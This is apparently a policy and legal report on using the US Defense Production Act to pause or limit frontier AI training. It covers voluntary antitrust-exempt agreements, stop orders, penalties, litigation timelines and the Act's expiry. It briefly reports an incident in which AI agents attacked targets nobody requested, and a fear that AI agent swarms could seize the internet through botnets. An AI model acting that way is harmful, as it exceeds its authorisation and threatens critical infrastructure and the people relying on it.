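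The agreement came 143 days after the delegation, even though hospitals were running out of masks. A developer could start and finish a 90-day training run in that time. Officials who wanted a voluntary agreement to affect a particular run would have to begin well before the developer did.

The second precedent is Trump's memorandum of June 11, 2026, published in the Federal Register, which expressly relies on section 708. Trump repeated the statutory words about a "direct threat" and explained in one sentence that limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks might prevent the country from making enough munitions. He then delegated the power to make agreements to the Secretary of War, who must still consult the Attorney General and the FTC. Executive Gov reported that Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, called the authority "a way for us to communicate and leverage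 industry".

The memorandum shows that a president needs to write very little to begin. Its delegation refers to agreements "to help provide for the national defense" and does not mention munitions, so the Pentagon might claim that it could also sponsor an agreement on AI. Relying on that claim would be risky for developers, because the only conditions Trump described concern munitions. If a court decided that his finding did not cover AI, they could lose their legal defense after they had already slowed down. Trump could remove this risk with a new finding of a few sentences that covers AI.

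### An agreement to limit training

Suppose the president finds that AI models are getting better at cyberattacks faster than utilities and software companies can repair their systems. Commerce sponsors an agreement that limits training for 180 days while they catch up. The agreement would need to cover at least the following:

- the companies taking part, and how others can join
- the defense purpose, and the repair program that the limit supports
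- the limit itself, such as 3 × 10^26 operations per company, counting every stage of training
- any exceptions, such as work under rated orders
- the evaluators who check compliance, and what they may tell other participants
- the conditions for lifting the limit early, and who decides whether they are met
- the end date, and how a company can leave

The limit has to be precise because it determines what the defense covers. The defense would not cover a side deal among the participants to delay a finished model or raise subscription prices. The agreement should therefore forbid them to discuss prices, customers and chip purchases. Evaluators should report each company's training figures to Commerce and tell its rivals only whether it has complied.

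An equal limit would affect companies very differently. A cluster of 100,000 chips, running at the same speed and 40% utilization as in the earlier example, could perform about 6.2 × 10^26 operations in 180 days:

| Chips | Operations possible in 180 days | Days of full-speed training before reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | Never reaches it |
| 100,000 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 87 |
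| 500,000 | 31 × 10^26 | 17 |

The largest developer would lose most of its advantage, so it might refuse to sign. It would probably prefer that every company cut its training by half, which would preserve its lead. Antitrust officials would probably like that option less, because it would protect the market leaders from competition.

The Attorney General's finding would be the hardest part of the procedure to support. Opponents would say that developers could share test results or warn one another about dangerous behavior without limiting anyone's training. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing legal routes give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

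The government's best answer would be that these measures make individual models safer but do not give utilities more time. It could add that a developer that slows down alone may just let a less careful competitor take the lead. Felstead notes that Anthropic has said this about a unilateral pause. The Attorney General would still have to explain why the agreement needed to last 180 days rather than 90, and why it limited training instead of only delaying the release of dangerous models.

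### Can section 708 cover a slowdown?

Before 2009, section 708 covered agreements that helped the country's defense through preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". An agreement to limit training would have been very hard to fit into those words. In 2009, Congress replaced them with "national defense", which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure.

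Opponents could point out that the section's heading still refers to expanding production, and argue that the Act exists to get the country more of what it needs, as officials tried to do with medical supplies and munitions. On this view, the antitrust defense protects competitors who cooperate to produce more, but not those who agree to produce less.

The developers have a good reply to the first point, because a heading cannot normally override the text beneath it. The second point is more serious, but producing less of one thing can help a defense program even if it frees no materials, and section 708, unlike the allocation power, does not require scarcity or the distribution of a resource. An agreement that gave utilities time to finish specific repairs would have a reasonable chance in court. One based on a general belief that AI is advancing too fast would be much easier to attack,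 because it would be hard to say which defense program it served.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This danger could support the first kind of agreement because it threatens critical infrastructure. The government would still need to name the defensive work it would do during the slowdown.

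The major questions doctrine would matter less here than for a compulsory stop order, because every participant would have agreed to the limit. Customers and competitors could still raise it by arguing that Congress had not clearly authorized the government to slow an entire industry.

### Companies that do not join

Section 708 cannot bind a company that declines to join an agreement. If three developers limited their training and a fourth did not, the fourth could keep all its chips running and try to overtake them. The developers could protect themselves by agreeing that the limit takes effect only after certain named companies have all signed, but any one of those companies could then block the limit by refusing to sign.

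The government must also ensure that the participants are "reasonably representative" of the industry or the relevant part of it. Two leading developers would have trouble meeting this condition if their smaller competitors stayed out. Section 708 also sets no penalty for a participant that leaves or cheats. The others would have to rely on the agreement's own terms, or on the government to end the agreement.

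Another gap is that the defense covers only American federal and state antitrust claims, so developers that sell in Europe could still face a case there. The title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that European officials may not welcome an agreement to compete less. A Chinese developer would have no obligation to slow down.

### The dispute over pacing in September 2026

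In the September essay, Amodei said AI had begun to speed up its own development, and safety work needed time to catch up. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on progress among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination, but not a halt to training. He acknowledged some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, and asked officials to mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

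Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Developers can do much safety work without an exemption and still need one to limit training together, but opponents of a section 708 agreement could quote Altman as evidence that an agreement was unnecessary.

Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Huamani reports that he called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why companies would want rules that could bankrupt them. His administration also wanted American developers to stay ahead of China. Amodei argued that developers could coordinate their pace without the United States losing its lead, though that would depend on how large the lead was and how long the slowdown lasted.

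David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down if they wanted to, but should not ask for anything in return. He thinks product liability should discipline developers, and opposes requiring approval for their models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In an interview summarized in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he said that the two companies already form a duopoly. He considers safety a company's basic duty, not something to trade for protection from antitrust or liability claims.

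Sacks is right that a company needs nobody's permission to make its own product safer, and his concern about a duopoly is a good reason to distrust a limit that preserves the leaders' advantage. His answer to competition is weaker. Liability might make each developer more careful, but it does not assure a developer that its rivals will slow down if it does.

Others shared his suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said his personal opinion was that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could collude and stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a "ruse" but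 also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

The disagreement was partly about how broad an exemption the companies wanted. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Section 708 falls between the two, because it can protect a limit on training, but only if officials have approved the limit and continue to supervise it.

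Trump's opposition is the main obstacle to a section 708 agreement. Hawley's opposition would not prevent one, because Congress has already passed the law. Ferguson could not veto one, because the sponsor and the Attorney General have to consult the FTC but do not need its consent. In November, Amodei turned to new legislation, proposing legal limits on the speed of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Such a law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring with one another. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

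## Enforcing an order and challenging it in court

A company that willfully disobeys an order under Title I commits a crime. Section 103 of the Act, in the U.S. Code, sets a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, the same as for defying a section 705 request. Homeland Security's version of the rules, in the eCFR's *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, repeats these figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) deleted them from Commerce's rules, which now refer to the Act instead.

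### Fines, inspections and injunctions

A company could face a fine of more than $10,000. A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, lets a court fine an organization up to $200,000 for an offense of this grade, or up to twice what the offender gained or others lost, if that is more. The Act does not exempt its offenses from that law. If prosecutors proved to a jury that a developer gained $48 million from ten days of forbidden training on 100,000 chips, the maximum fine would be $96 million. But nobody knows what ten days of an unfinished run are worth, and a judge can decline to base the fine on gain or loss if doing so would complicate sentencing too much.

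Without that proof, the fine would be trivial for a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, which takes in $10,000 every 16 seconds and $200,000 in just over five minutes. To convict the company or an executive, prosecutors would also have to prove that the violation was willful, which ordinarily means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. If Commerce thinks a violation was inadvertent, it can tell the company in writing what to correct, and may treat a failure to make the correction as willful.

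The rules also cover companies that help others violate an order. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) prohibits conspiring to violate an order, or delivering an item with reason to believe that the recipient will use it in a violation. A cloud provider might dispute whether computing time is an "item", but it could still face a conspiracy charge if it knowingly kept a forbidden run going.

Commerce can check whether a run has stopped by using its section 705 powers to demand records and inspect the data center. Companies must keep records of covered transactions for at least three years. If a company refuses entry, or Commerce expects it to, the department can ask a court for a warrant without telling the company first. Officials would probably want the cluster's job logs and electricity records, since 100,000 chips draw far more power in training than when idle. They would have to rely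 on such checks more than they do for the August 2026 order on battery and tungsten scrap, because a training run doesn't cross a border. Customs officers can detain a forbidden shipment of scrap there, as *BIS Imposes Critical Minerals Export Restrictions on Black Mass and Tungsten Waste* (Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The government's most useful tool is an injunction. Section 706 lets the president ask a federal court for one when he judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to. If the government shows this, an injunction or other order "shall be granted without bond", so the government does not have to put up money in case it turns out to be wrong. Judges still have some discretion despite the word "shall", because in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) the Supreme Court read almost identical wording in a wartime price-control law as letting a judge refuse an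 injunction.

Once a judge issues an injunction, defying it is contempt of court, and the Act's $10,000 limit does not cap the fines for contempt. A judge can set a daily fine and raise it until the company obeys. In 2023 Twitter was three days late in giving prosecutors data from Donald Trump's account. A judge had set a fine of $50,000 that doubled every day, so the company owed $350,000. A fine that started at $1 million and doubled daily would total $127 million after a week.

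A developer on trial for disobeying Commerce could probably argue that the order was unlawful. If it disobeys an injunction, though, it usually can't defend itself against criminal contempt by arguing that the judge was wrong. The Supreme Court established this in 1947, in a case about coal miners who struck while the government was running their mines. The company has to obey the injunction while it appeals.

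Waiting for the Act to expire would not protect a company either. Under section 706, a company can still be prosecuted or sued after a power ends for what it did while the power was in force.

### Protection for a company that obeys

A cloud provider that takes chips away from a customer to fill a government order will usually break a contract. But under Section 707, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid.

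The 1950 text of section 707 referred to a person's act resulting from "his compliance", but Congress deleted "his" in 1952. As a result, if a provider obeys an order and an AI developer therefore delivers a model late to its customers, the developer can argue that section 707 protects it too, even though it received no order.

The leading case on delayed deliveries is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered 90 jets to Eastern a combined 7,426 days late, and blamed military work that had taken priority at its suppliers. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. The appeals court threw out the verdict and held that the manufacturer could rely on the government's informal requests for priority as well as on formal rated orders.

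The meatpackers' experience in 2020 shows why a company should not rely too much on that part of the decision. That April, as COVID-19 spread through meat plants, President Trump signed an order under the Act that found meat and poultry scarce and essential and gave the Agriculture Secretary power to keep plants running. Workers in Texas who had caught the disease, and relatives of some who had died, sued Tyson Foods. The company tried to move the lawsuits to federal court, arguing that it had acted under federal direction. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), the same appeals court refused to allow the move because officials had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never ordered it to.

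*Glenn* decided which court would hear the lawsuits and did not interpret section 707, but it suggests how judges might treat a developer that pauses a training run after a cabinet secretary phones with concerns, and then misses its deadlines. In Eastern's case, the government had an established system for prioritizing military work and could issue formal ratings if a supplier refused. Tyson had only encouragement and a presidential order that gave someone else the power to act. A developer that gets such a call should ask for a written order before it pauses the run.

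Section 707 has other limits. The companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange under Vietnam-era orders settled veterans' claims and asked the government to reimburse them, but in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the section gives immunity, not reimbursement. The government also argued that the section covers only claims by customers whose orders were displaced. The Court left that question open, so a provider that rushed a government job and exposed another customer's data might not be protected.

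The harm must also result from obeying the order. If a provider had suitable idle chips but took a customer's chips anyway, the customer could argue that the order did not cause its loss. A refund for computing that a customer paid for but never received is arguably not "damages".

### Asking Commerce for relief

The developer should first ask Commerce to explain anything unclear and request an adjustment or exception. The Code of Federal Regulations allows an adjustment or exception if the order causes undue or exceptional hardship that others in a similar position do not generally suffer, or if following it would defeat the purpose of the Act.

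Commerce can weaken a hardship claim by drafting its order to spread the burden evenly. A developer has an obvious complaint if Commerce stops its run and spares four similar ones, but not if Commerce takes the same share of all five clusters, because each developer then suffers what the others do. A developer might do better with the second ground, for instance by showing that the reserved chips are idle or that its own run supports a military program.

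Commerce has 25 working days to answer the request. The developer can appeal a refusal to an assistant secretary within 45 days, and that official must decide within "a reasonable time". Neither the request nor the appeal suspends the order unless officials agree in writing. Both procedures were still in part 700 after the July 2026 changes, according to the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, though their details may have changed.

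The August 2026 scrap order is more generous. Commerce said it intended to answer requests for exceptions within 14 days, though Beveridge & Diamond's *New U.S. Restrictions on Export of Black Mass from Recycling Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) cautions that this is not a firm deadline. Commerce listed irreparable harm and the need for more time as possible grounds, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that Commerce can grant interim relief while it considers a request. Recyclers need the exceptions because almost all the capacity to refine shredded batteries is in Asia. Under the ordinary 25-day procedure, much of a 60-day stop order could pass before Commerce had to reply, so a developer should ask for interim relief on the first day.

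### What section 709 takes away

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish most proposed rules for comment and lets courts strike down agency decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts "any regulation" from sections 551 through 559 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which contain the ordinary requirements for making rules and holding hearings.

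Section 709 substitutes a simpler procedure, with at least 30 days for public comment. An official who finds that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make this impracticable can issue a temporary regulation first, but must take comments before making it final. Trump made his finding for the scrap order on July 30, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). Commerce published the order a week later, and it took effect on August 27, only four weeks after the finding. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, advises companies to comment, partly to preserve their rights in a later challenge.

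The exemption does not extend past section 559, so it does not cover the judicial review provisions in sections 701 through 706. A court can therefore still decide whether Commerce exceeded its powers, ignored its own rules or acted arbitrarily. Before 1992, the exemption covered all "functions exercised" under the Act. A developer can argue that Congress narrowed it deliberately, and that an order addressed to one company is not a "regulation" and so is not exempt. The second argument would gain the developer little even if it succeeded, because the ordinary rules rarely require a formal hearing for such an order.

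The government has a better argument for limiting review. Courts cannot review a decision under the Administrative Procedure Act if Congress left it entirely to an official's discretion. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a law that let the head of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable". The Supreme Court held that this wording ruled out review under the Act but still allowed the employee to bring constitutional claims. Section 101 has similar wording, referring to what the president "shall deem necessary or appropriate". The developer would answer that Commerce's rules, unlike the CIA law, give a judge criteria for reviewing the order, such as a shortage, an end date and a fair division of the burden.

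A developer's options in court also depend on who signs the order. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency, so a developer cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge his own decision as arbitrary. It could still argue that he lacked the power to issue the order or violated the Constitution. A developer would therefore rather face an order from the Commerce Secretary.

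### Complying under protest and going to court

A developer that thinks an order is unlawful has good reason to obey it and sue at once, as Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do. Disobeying risks prosecution, while section 707 protects a company that follows an order later found invalid. A short letter saying that the developer is complying under protest would make clear that it has not accepted the order.

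A developer does not have to finish Commerce's appeal process before suing. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an agency can require an internal appeal before a lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it suspends its decision during that appeal. Commerce's rules keep the order in force while an appeal is pending.

A developer would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, and then for a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. For either one, a judge considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, how the hardship to each side compares, and whether blocking the government's order would serve the public interest.

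To show harm, the developer would argue that it can't recover lost time and probably can't recover its losses, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow damages and Fifth Amendment claims for compensation are slow and uncertain. The government would point to the saved checkpoint and call the delay an ordinary business loss. The public interest would probably favor the government while utilities were repairing the grid. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on naval sonar training because the Navy's need to train outweighed possible harm to whales.

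The developer would therefore find it hard to get a restraining order against the specimen order for grid repairs unless it had clear evidence that nobody needed the chips. An order that stopped a training run only because the model was dangerous would be easier to challenge on legal grounds, but a judge might hesitate to lift it after only a few days of reading classified evidence.

Earlier disputes give some idea of how quickly courts act. Truman seized the steel mills on April 8, 1952, and a judge refused a restraining order the next day. A second judge blocked the seizure on April 30, and an appeals court put that ruling on hold the same day. Anthropic won its preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued.

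Either side can immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction, but usually not one on a restraining order. A victory might help only the company that won it, because in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court sharply limited injunctions that protect nonparties. If Commerce stopped training runs at five developers, all five should probably sue.

### Deference and pretext

Judges decide for themselves what "allocate" means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and the tariff decision shows that the Court will not simply accept a president's reading of an emergency power. Courts defer much more to officials on facts and predictions. A judge is unlikely to second-guess a finding that attackers threaten the power grid, or to recalculate how many chips the utilities need if the government has put its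 estimates in writing.

Courts' deference to officials has limits, even in an emergency. In 1931 the governor of Texas used troops and martial law to restrict production in the East Texas oil fields. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court reviewed the evidence itself rather than treating his declaration of an emergency as conclusive. It found nothing that justified military rule and upheld an injunction against him. A state governor gets less deference on security than a president does, but the case is useful to a developer because officials had used a claimed emergency to restrict lawful production.

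The Supreme Court has treated evidence of pretext (a stated reason that is not the real one) differently for a cabinet secretary than for the president. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court thought the evidence could support adding the question, but it rejected the decision because the explanation seemed "contrived". In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld the president's limits on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite his earlier calls to ban Muslims, because the policy could plausibly have rested on security concerns.

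Therefore, if a developer had an email showing that officials wanted to stop its model and then looked for a grid program to justify doing so, it would have a much stronger case against Commerce than against the president. The email still would not guarantee a win against Commerce. The two courts that heard Anthropic's cases considered much the same conduct but disagreed about whether the government's fear was genuine. A court that finds a pretext may also just send the decision back to Commerce, which could then issue a new order with an honest explanation.

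An order issued for mixed motives is easier to defend. The government gave two reasons for the law forcing TikTok's sale: data collection by China and Chinese control over what users see. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 based only on the first, because it was satisfied that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. Commerce could likewise argue that it would have taken the same chips for grid repairs whatever model they were training.

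### Is training a model a form of speech?

If officials ordered a developer to retrain its model, the developer could argue that the government was forcing it to express something it rejects. Its main precedent would be *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that choosing and arranging other people's speech for a feed is expressive.

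A developer makes comparable choices when it decides which answers to reward in training, what the model should refuse and what tone it should take. Anthropic publishes a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The argument is that the government can't make a developer produce a model that gives answers the developer has trained it not to give, just as it can't make a newspaper print an article.

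The government would answer that nobody at the company chooses a particular reply and that most users do not take it for the company's opinion. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Rozenshtein calls the question "genuinely unsettled".

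The strength of a First Amendment claim would depend largely on what the retrained model was for. An order to make a public chatbot praise a government policy would be an easy case for the developer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is harder, because a model that picks out targets or sorts intercepted messages does work closer to a machine's than an author's. If it ran only on classified systems, no member of the public would read its output or attribute it to Anthropic. The company's best reply would be that the First Amendment also protects people from having to create speech for a private customer, as the Court held for a website designer in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023).

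An order to stop computing raises a different problem because it does not compel anyone to speak. If Commerce took chips from every large user to repair the grid, the effect on speech would be incidental. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure stopped the sale of books. The developer could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), where the Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that only a few large newspapers had to pay. That precedent would help if the order singled out AI developers, but much less if it applied to all unrated computing.

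The developer's claim becomes stronger if officials stop the training run because of what the finished model might tell people, such as how to make a biological weapon. The government would then be restricting information because of its content, before anyone had received it, which courts rarely allow. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The developer would have less protection if officials feared that the model would attack computer networks by itself, because that would be conduct rather than speech.

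### A stop order, day by day

Suppose Commerce serves the specimen order on Thursday, February 25, 2027, a week after the developer began its training run. The order suspends training on the reserved cluster from 6:00 p.m. on March 1.

| Day | Event | Can the developer train on the reserved cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (February 25) | Commerce serves the cloud provider and sends the developer a copy | Yes |
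| 1 (February 26) | The developer asks Commerce for an exception and interim relief, sues, and requests a restraining order | Yes |
| 4 (March 1) | The developer saves a checkpoint and the provider suspends the run | Until 6:00 p.m. |
| 6 (March 3) | The judge rules on the restraining order | Only if the judge grants it |
| 18 (March 15) | Commerce reviews demand for the chips, and the judge rules on a preliminary injunction | Only if Commerce releases chips or the judge blocks the order |
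| 36 (April 2) | Commerce must answer the request for an exception | Only if Commerce grants it or a court has blocked the order |
| 63 (April 29) | The order expires at the end of the day | Yes, from April 30 |

The dates of the two rulings are estimates, and the second is based on the 17 days that Anthropic waited. Before the March 1 deadline, a judge who wanted more time could also pause the order for a few days, in which case the run would never stop.

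If the judge refuses the restraining order but later grants the injunction, the developer loses 14 days of training on the reserved cluster. It can meanwhile train on any other chips it has, because the specimen order covers only that cluster. An order aimed at the model would stop training on all chips from day 4. If Commerce had made the order effective immediately, the developer would also have lost the first four days, along with any work since its last checkpoint.

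The developer cannot defy this order and risk prosecution, because the provider controls the machines. The provider may not want to contest the order, especially if utilities are paying for the chips. A developer that owned its cluster could physically keep training after March 1, and Commerce would then have to ask a court for its own injunction.

If the developer loses on day 18, an appeals court might not rule before the order expires on April 29. Courts normally dismiss a case once the disputed order has expired, but they make an exception for disputes that end too soon for full review and are likely to recur. The developer could use that exception if Commerce seemed likely to issue another order. An appeal within Commerce could finish even later. If the department denied the developer an exemption from the order on April 2, the developer would have until May 17 to appeal, 18 days after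 the order expired.

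## Renewing or rewriting the Act

An order served in February 2027, like the one in the example above, would have no legal basis unless Congress extends the Act first. Section 717, the sunset clause, ends most of the Act's powers on December 11, 2026. Congress has reauthorized the Act at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every year and a half, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some extensions lasted five years and others only a few months.

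### Three extensions and a gap

In 2018 Congress used its annual defense authorization act to extend the powers until September 30, 2025. Congress did not renew them in time, and the government shut down the next day for lack of funding. The powers remained lapsed until November 12, when President Trump signed a stopgap funding law. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) describes that law, which funded many agencies until January 30, 2026. The law also extended a number of expiring programs, and it extended the Act to the same January date. Congress later moved the date to September 30, 2026.

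The current deadline comes from another stopgap, whose only change to the Act is to replace "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in section 717 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed it 90–6 on August 8 and the House passed it 370–48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day.

During the 2025 gap, officials could not use the Act to place a new rated order, allocate anything or finance new production. A 29-day training run, like the one in the reporting example, could have started and finished before the powers returned. The gap gave less relief to a company that had already accepted a rated order, because section 717 preserves contracts made before the powers expire.

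The legal status of an order placed while the powers have lapsed is less clear. Congress extends the Act by changing the date in section 717, so the amended text reads as though the powers had never ended. The government could argue that the extension validates whatever officials did during the lapse. But it could not criminally punish a company for ignoring such an order during the lapse, because the Constitution forbids Congress to make conduct criminal after the fact.

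An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the entire Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order that let officials demand priority for military supplies under other laws, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act. A president could use those laws again after December 11, but they would not help a civilian agency that wanted computing to repair the power grid.

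### What Congress may do by December 11

As of December 7, congressional leaders had not agreed on how to keep the government open past December 11. Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants a single package, and on December 3 he took a procedural step toward combining a stopgap funding bill with the annual defense authorization bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The talks depend partly on a proposal to block money for offensive operations against Iran while paying to replace used munitions.

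House Republican leaders reportedly prefer a separate funding bill, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, has demanded one with no additions (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). The White House has suggested funding the government until March 31, while some Democrats want a February deadline (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

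Funding the government does not by itself extend the Act. The September law put the funding in one division and the Act's extension in another, next to extensions for grain inspection and food aid. If the House got a funding-only bill, the government could stay open while the Act lapsed. Rosenberg's list of items for the Senate package includes a farm bill and a possible renewal of surveillance powers, but not the Act. This omission is weak evidence that Congress will let the Act expire, since the September extension took one sentence and negotiators could add another at the last minute.

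### What would survive a lapse

The sunset clause covers Titles I, III and VII but exempts four sections:

| Section | U.S. Code | What it does | Effect on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 50 U.S.C. 4514 | Bars wage and price controls under the Act unless Congress approves them | Limits the government, not the developer |
| 707 | 50 U.S.C. 4557 | Protects companies from liability for obeying orders | Protects a developer that complied |
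| 708 | 50 U.S.C. 4558 | Lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements | None unless the developer joins |
| 721 | 50 U.S.C. 4565 | Lets the president block or undo foreign investments that threaten national security | Can stop a deal or put conditions on it |

Only section 721 would let the government force an unwilling developer to do anything. It is the basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. If a Gulf state's investment fund wanted a large stake in a developer, the committee could insist on protections for the model's weights, and the president could block the deal. Neither could use this power to stop a training run at a developer with no foreign investment to review.

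The list does not include the rated order, the allocation order, the hoarding ban or the section 705 survey. Officials could still claim some of this authority under the 1975 law that preserves the energy power in section 101(c), and under the disputed wording that may keep section 705 in force for two more years, but they would have no general power to allocate chips.

A lapse would also make some of the permanent sections harder to interpret. Section 708 refers to "national defense", but section 702, which defines that term, would expire. A court would probably keep using Congress's definition, though an opponent of an agreement to slow AI training could argue for a narrower, military meaning. Companies negotiating such an agreement during a lapse would want Congress to settle the definition first.

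Section 707 raises a harder problem for cloud providers. If a provider accepted a rated order on December 1 for chips it must supply in January, and the Act lapsed on December 11, the provider would still have a contract with the government. But a customer who lost chips could argue that section 707 does not cover the loss, because nothing required the provider to put the government first after the Act lapsed. The provider would answer that the priority was part of the obligation it had accepted, and that section 717 preserves such obligations. The provider has the better argument, but it should ask the government to confirm the order's status in writing before taking chips from any customer.

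Standing allocation orders are more vulnerable to a lapse because they are not contracts. Commerce's August 2026 order on battery and tungsten scrap, for example, rests on section 101. If that section lapsed, an exporter would have good reason to claim that the order had ended too, so the first lawsuit over a lapse might well concern this order.

The sunset clause does not cover Title VIII, which Congress added to the Act in December 2025 to restrict American investment in certain foreign technology companies. Title VIII could prevent a US developer from buying a stake in a Chinese competitor, but it gives officials no control over what the developer trains in the United States.

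### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives with two other Republicans and two Democrats on February 25, 2026. Hegseth had given Anthropic his ultimatum the day before, but a bill this long must have been in preparation well before then. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15. It would extend the Act to September 30, 2031 and renumber most of it (section 705, for example, would become section 305).

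Its best-known change is a new condition on Title I. The president would have to be addressing one of three things:

- a national emergency that the president has declared
- a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act
- a public health emergency determined by the Secretary of Health and Human Services

The Congressional Research Service describes this as a possible limit on all of Title I, but the bill's wording is narrower. It puts the condition in section 101(b), alongside the scarcity findings, and that subsection applies only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An ordinary rated order does not do that. The Pentagon routinely places rated orders without finding a shortage each time, and it seems unlikely that the committee voted unanimously to make each one depend on an emergency. If Congress wants the condition to cover every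 use of Title I, it should put that condition in section 101(a).

Even the broad reading would not restrain a president much. Presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force and can declare another with a signature. The government might not need a new declaration for an order about AI-assisted hacking, because President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015 and his successors have renewed it.

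### How the bill would change a stop order

The example order for grid repairs would probably still be allowed under the new condition. Even if section 101(b) applied to an order for one cluster, an attack on the power grid would easily justify declaring an emergency. An order aimed at a dangerous model could also meet the emergency condition, but it would still have its main weakness, which is that there is no shortage.

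The bill would have more effect on a national restriction, such as a cap on how many chips any cloud provider may rent to one customer. Controls on general distribution could last a year at most, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential. Developers would therefore know the rule had to end within about 18 months. This could also help the government defend such a rule in court, because the lack of a time limit counted against Trump in the tariff case.

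H.R. 7688 would also delete the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that the president could set the terms of an allocation only as he deemed "necessary". This would give a developer a slightly better argument against conditions that have little to do with the shortage. But the president would still decide what is necessary, and a judge who is reluctant to review that decision now would have much the same reason not to review it under the new wording.

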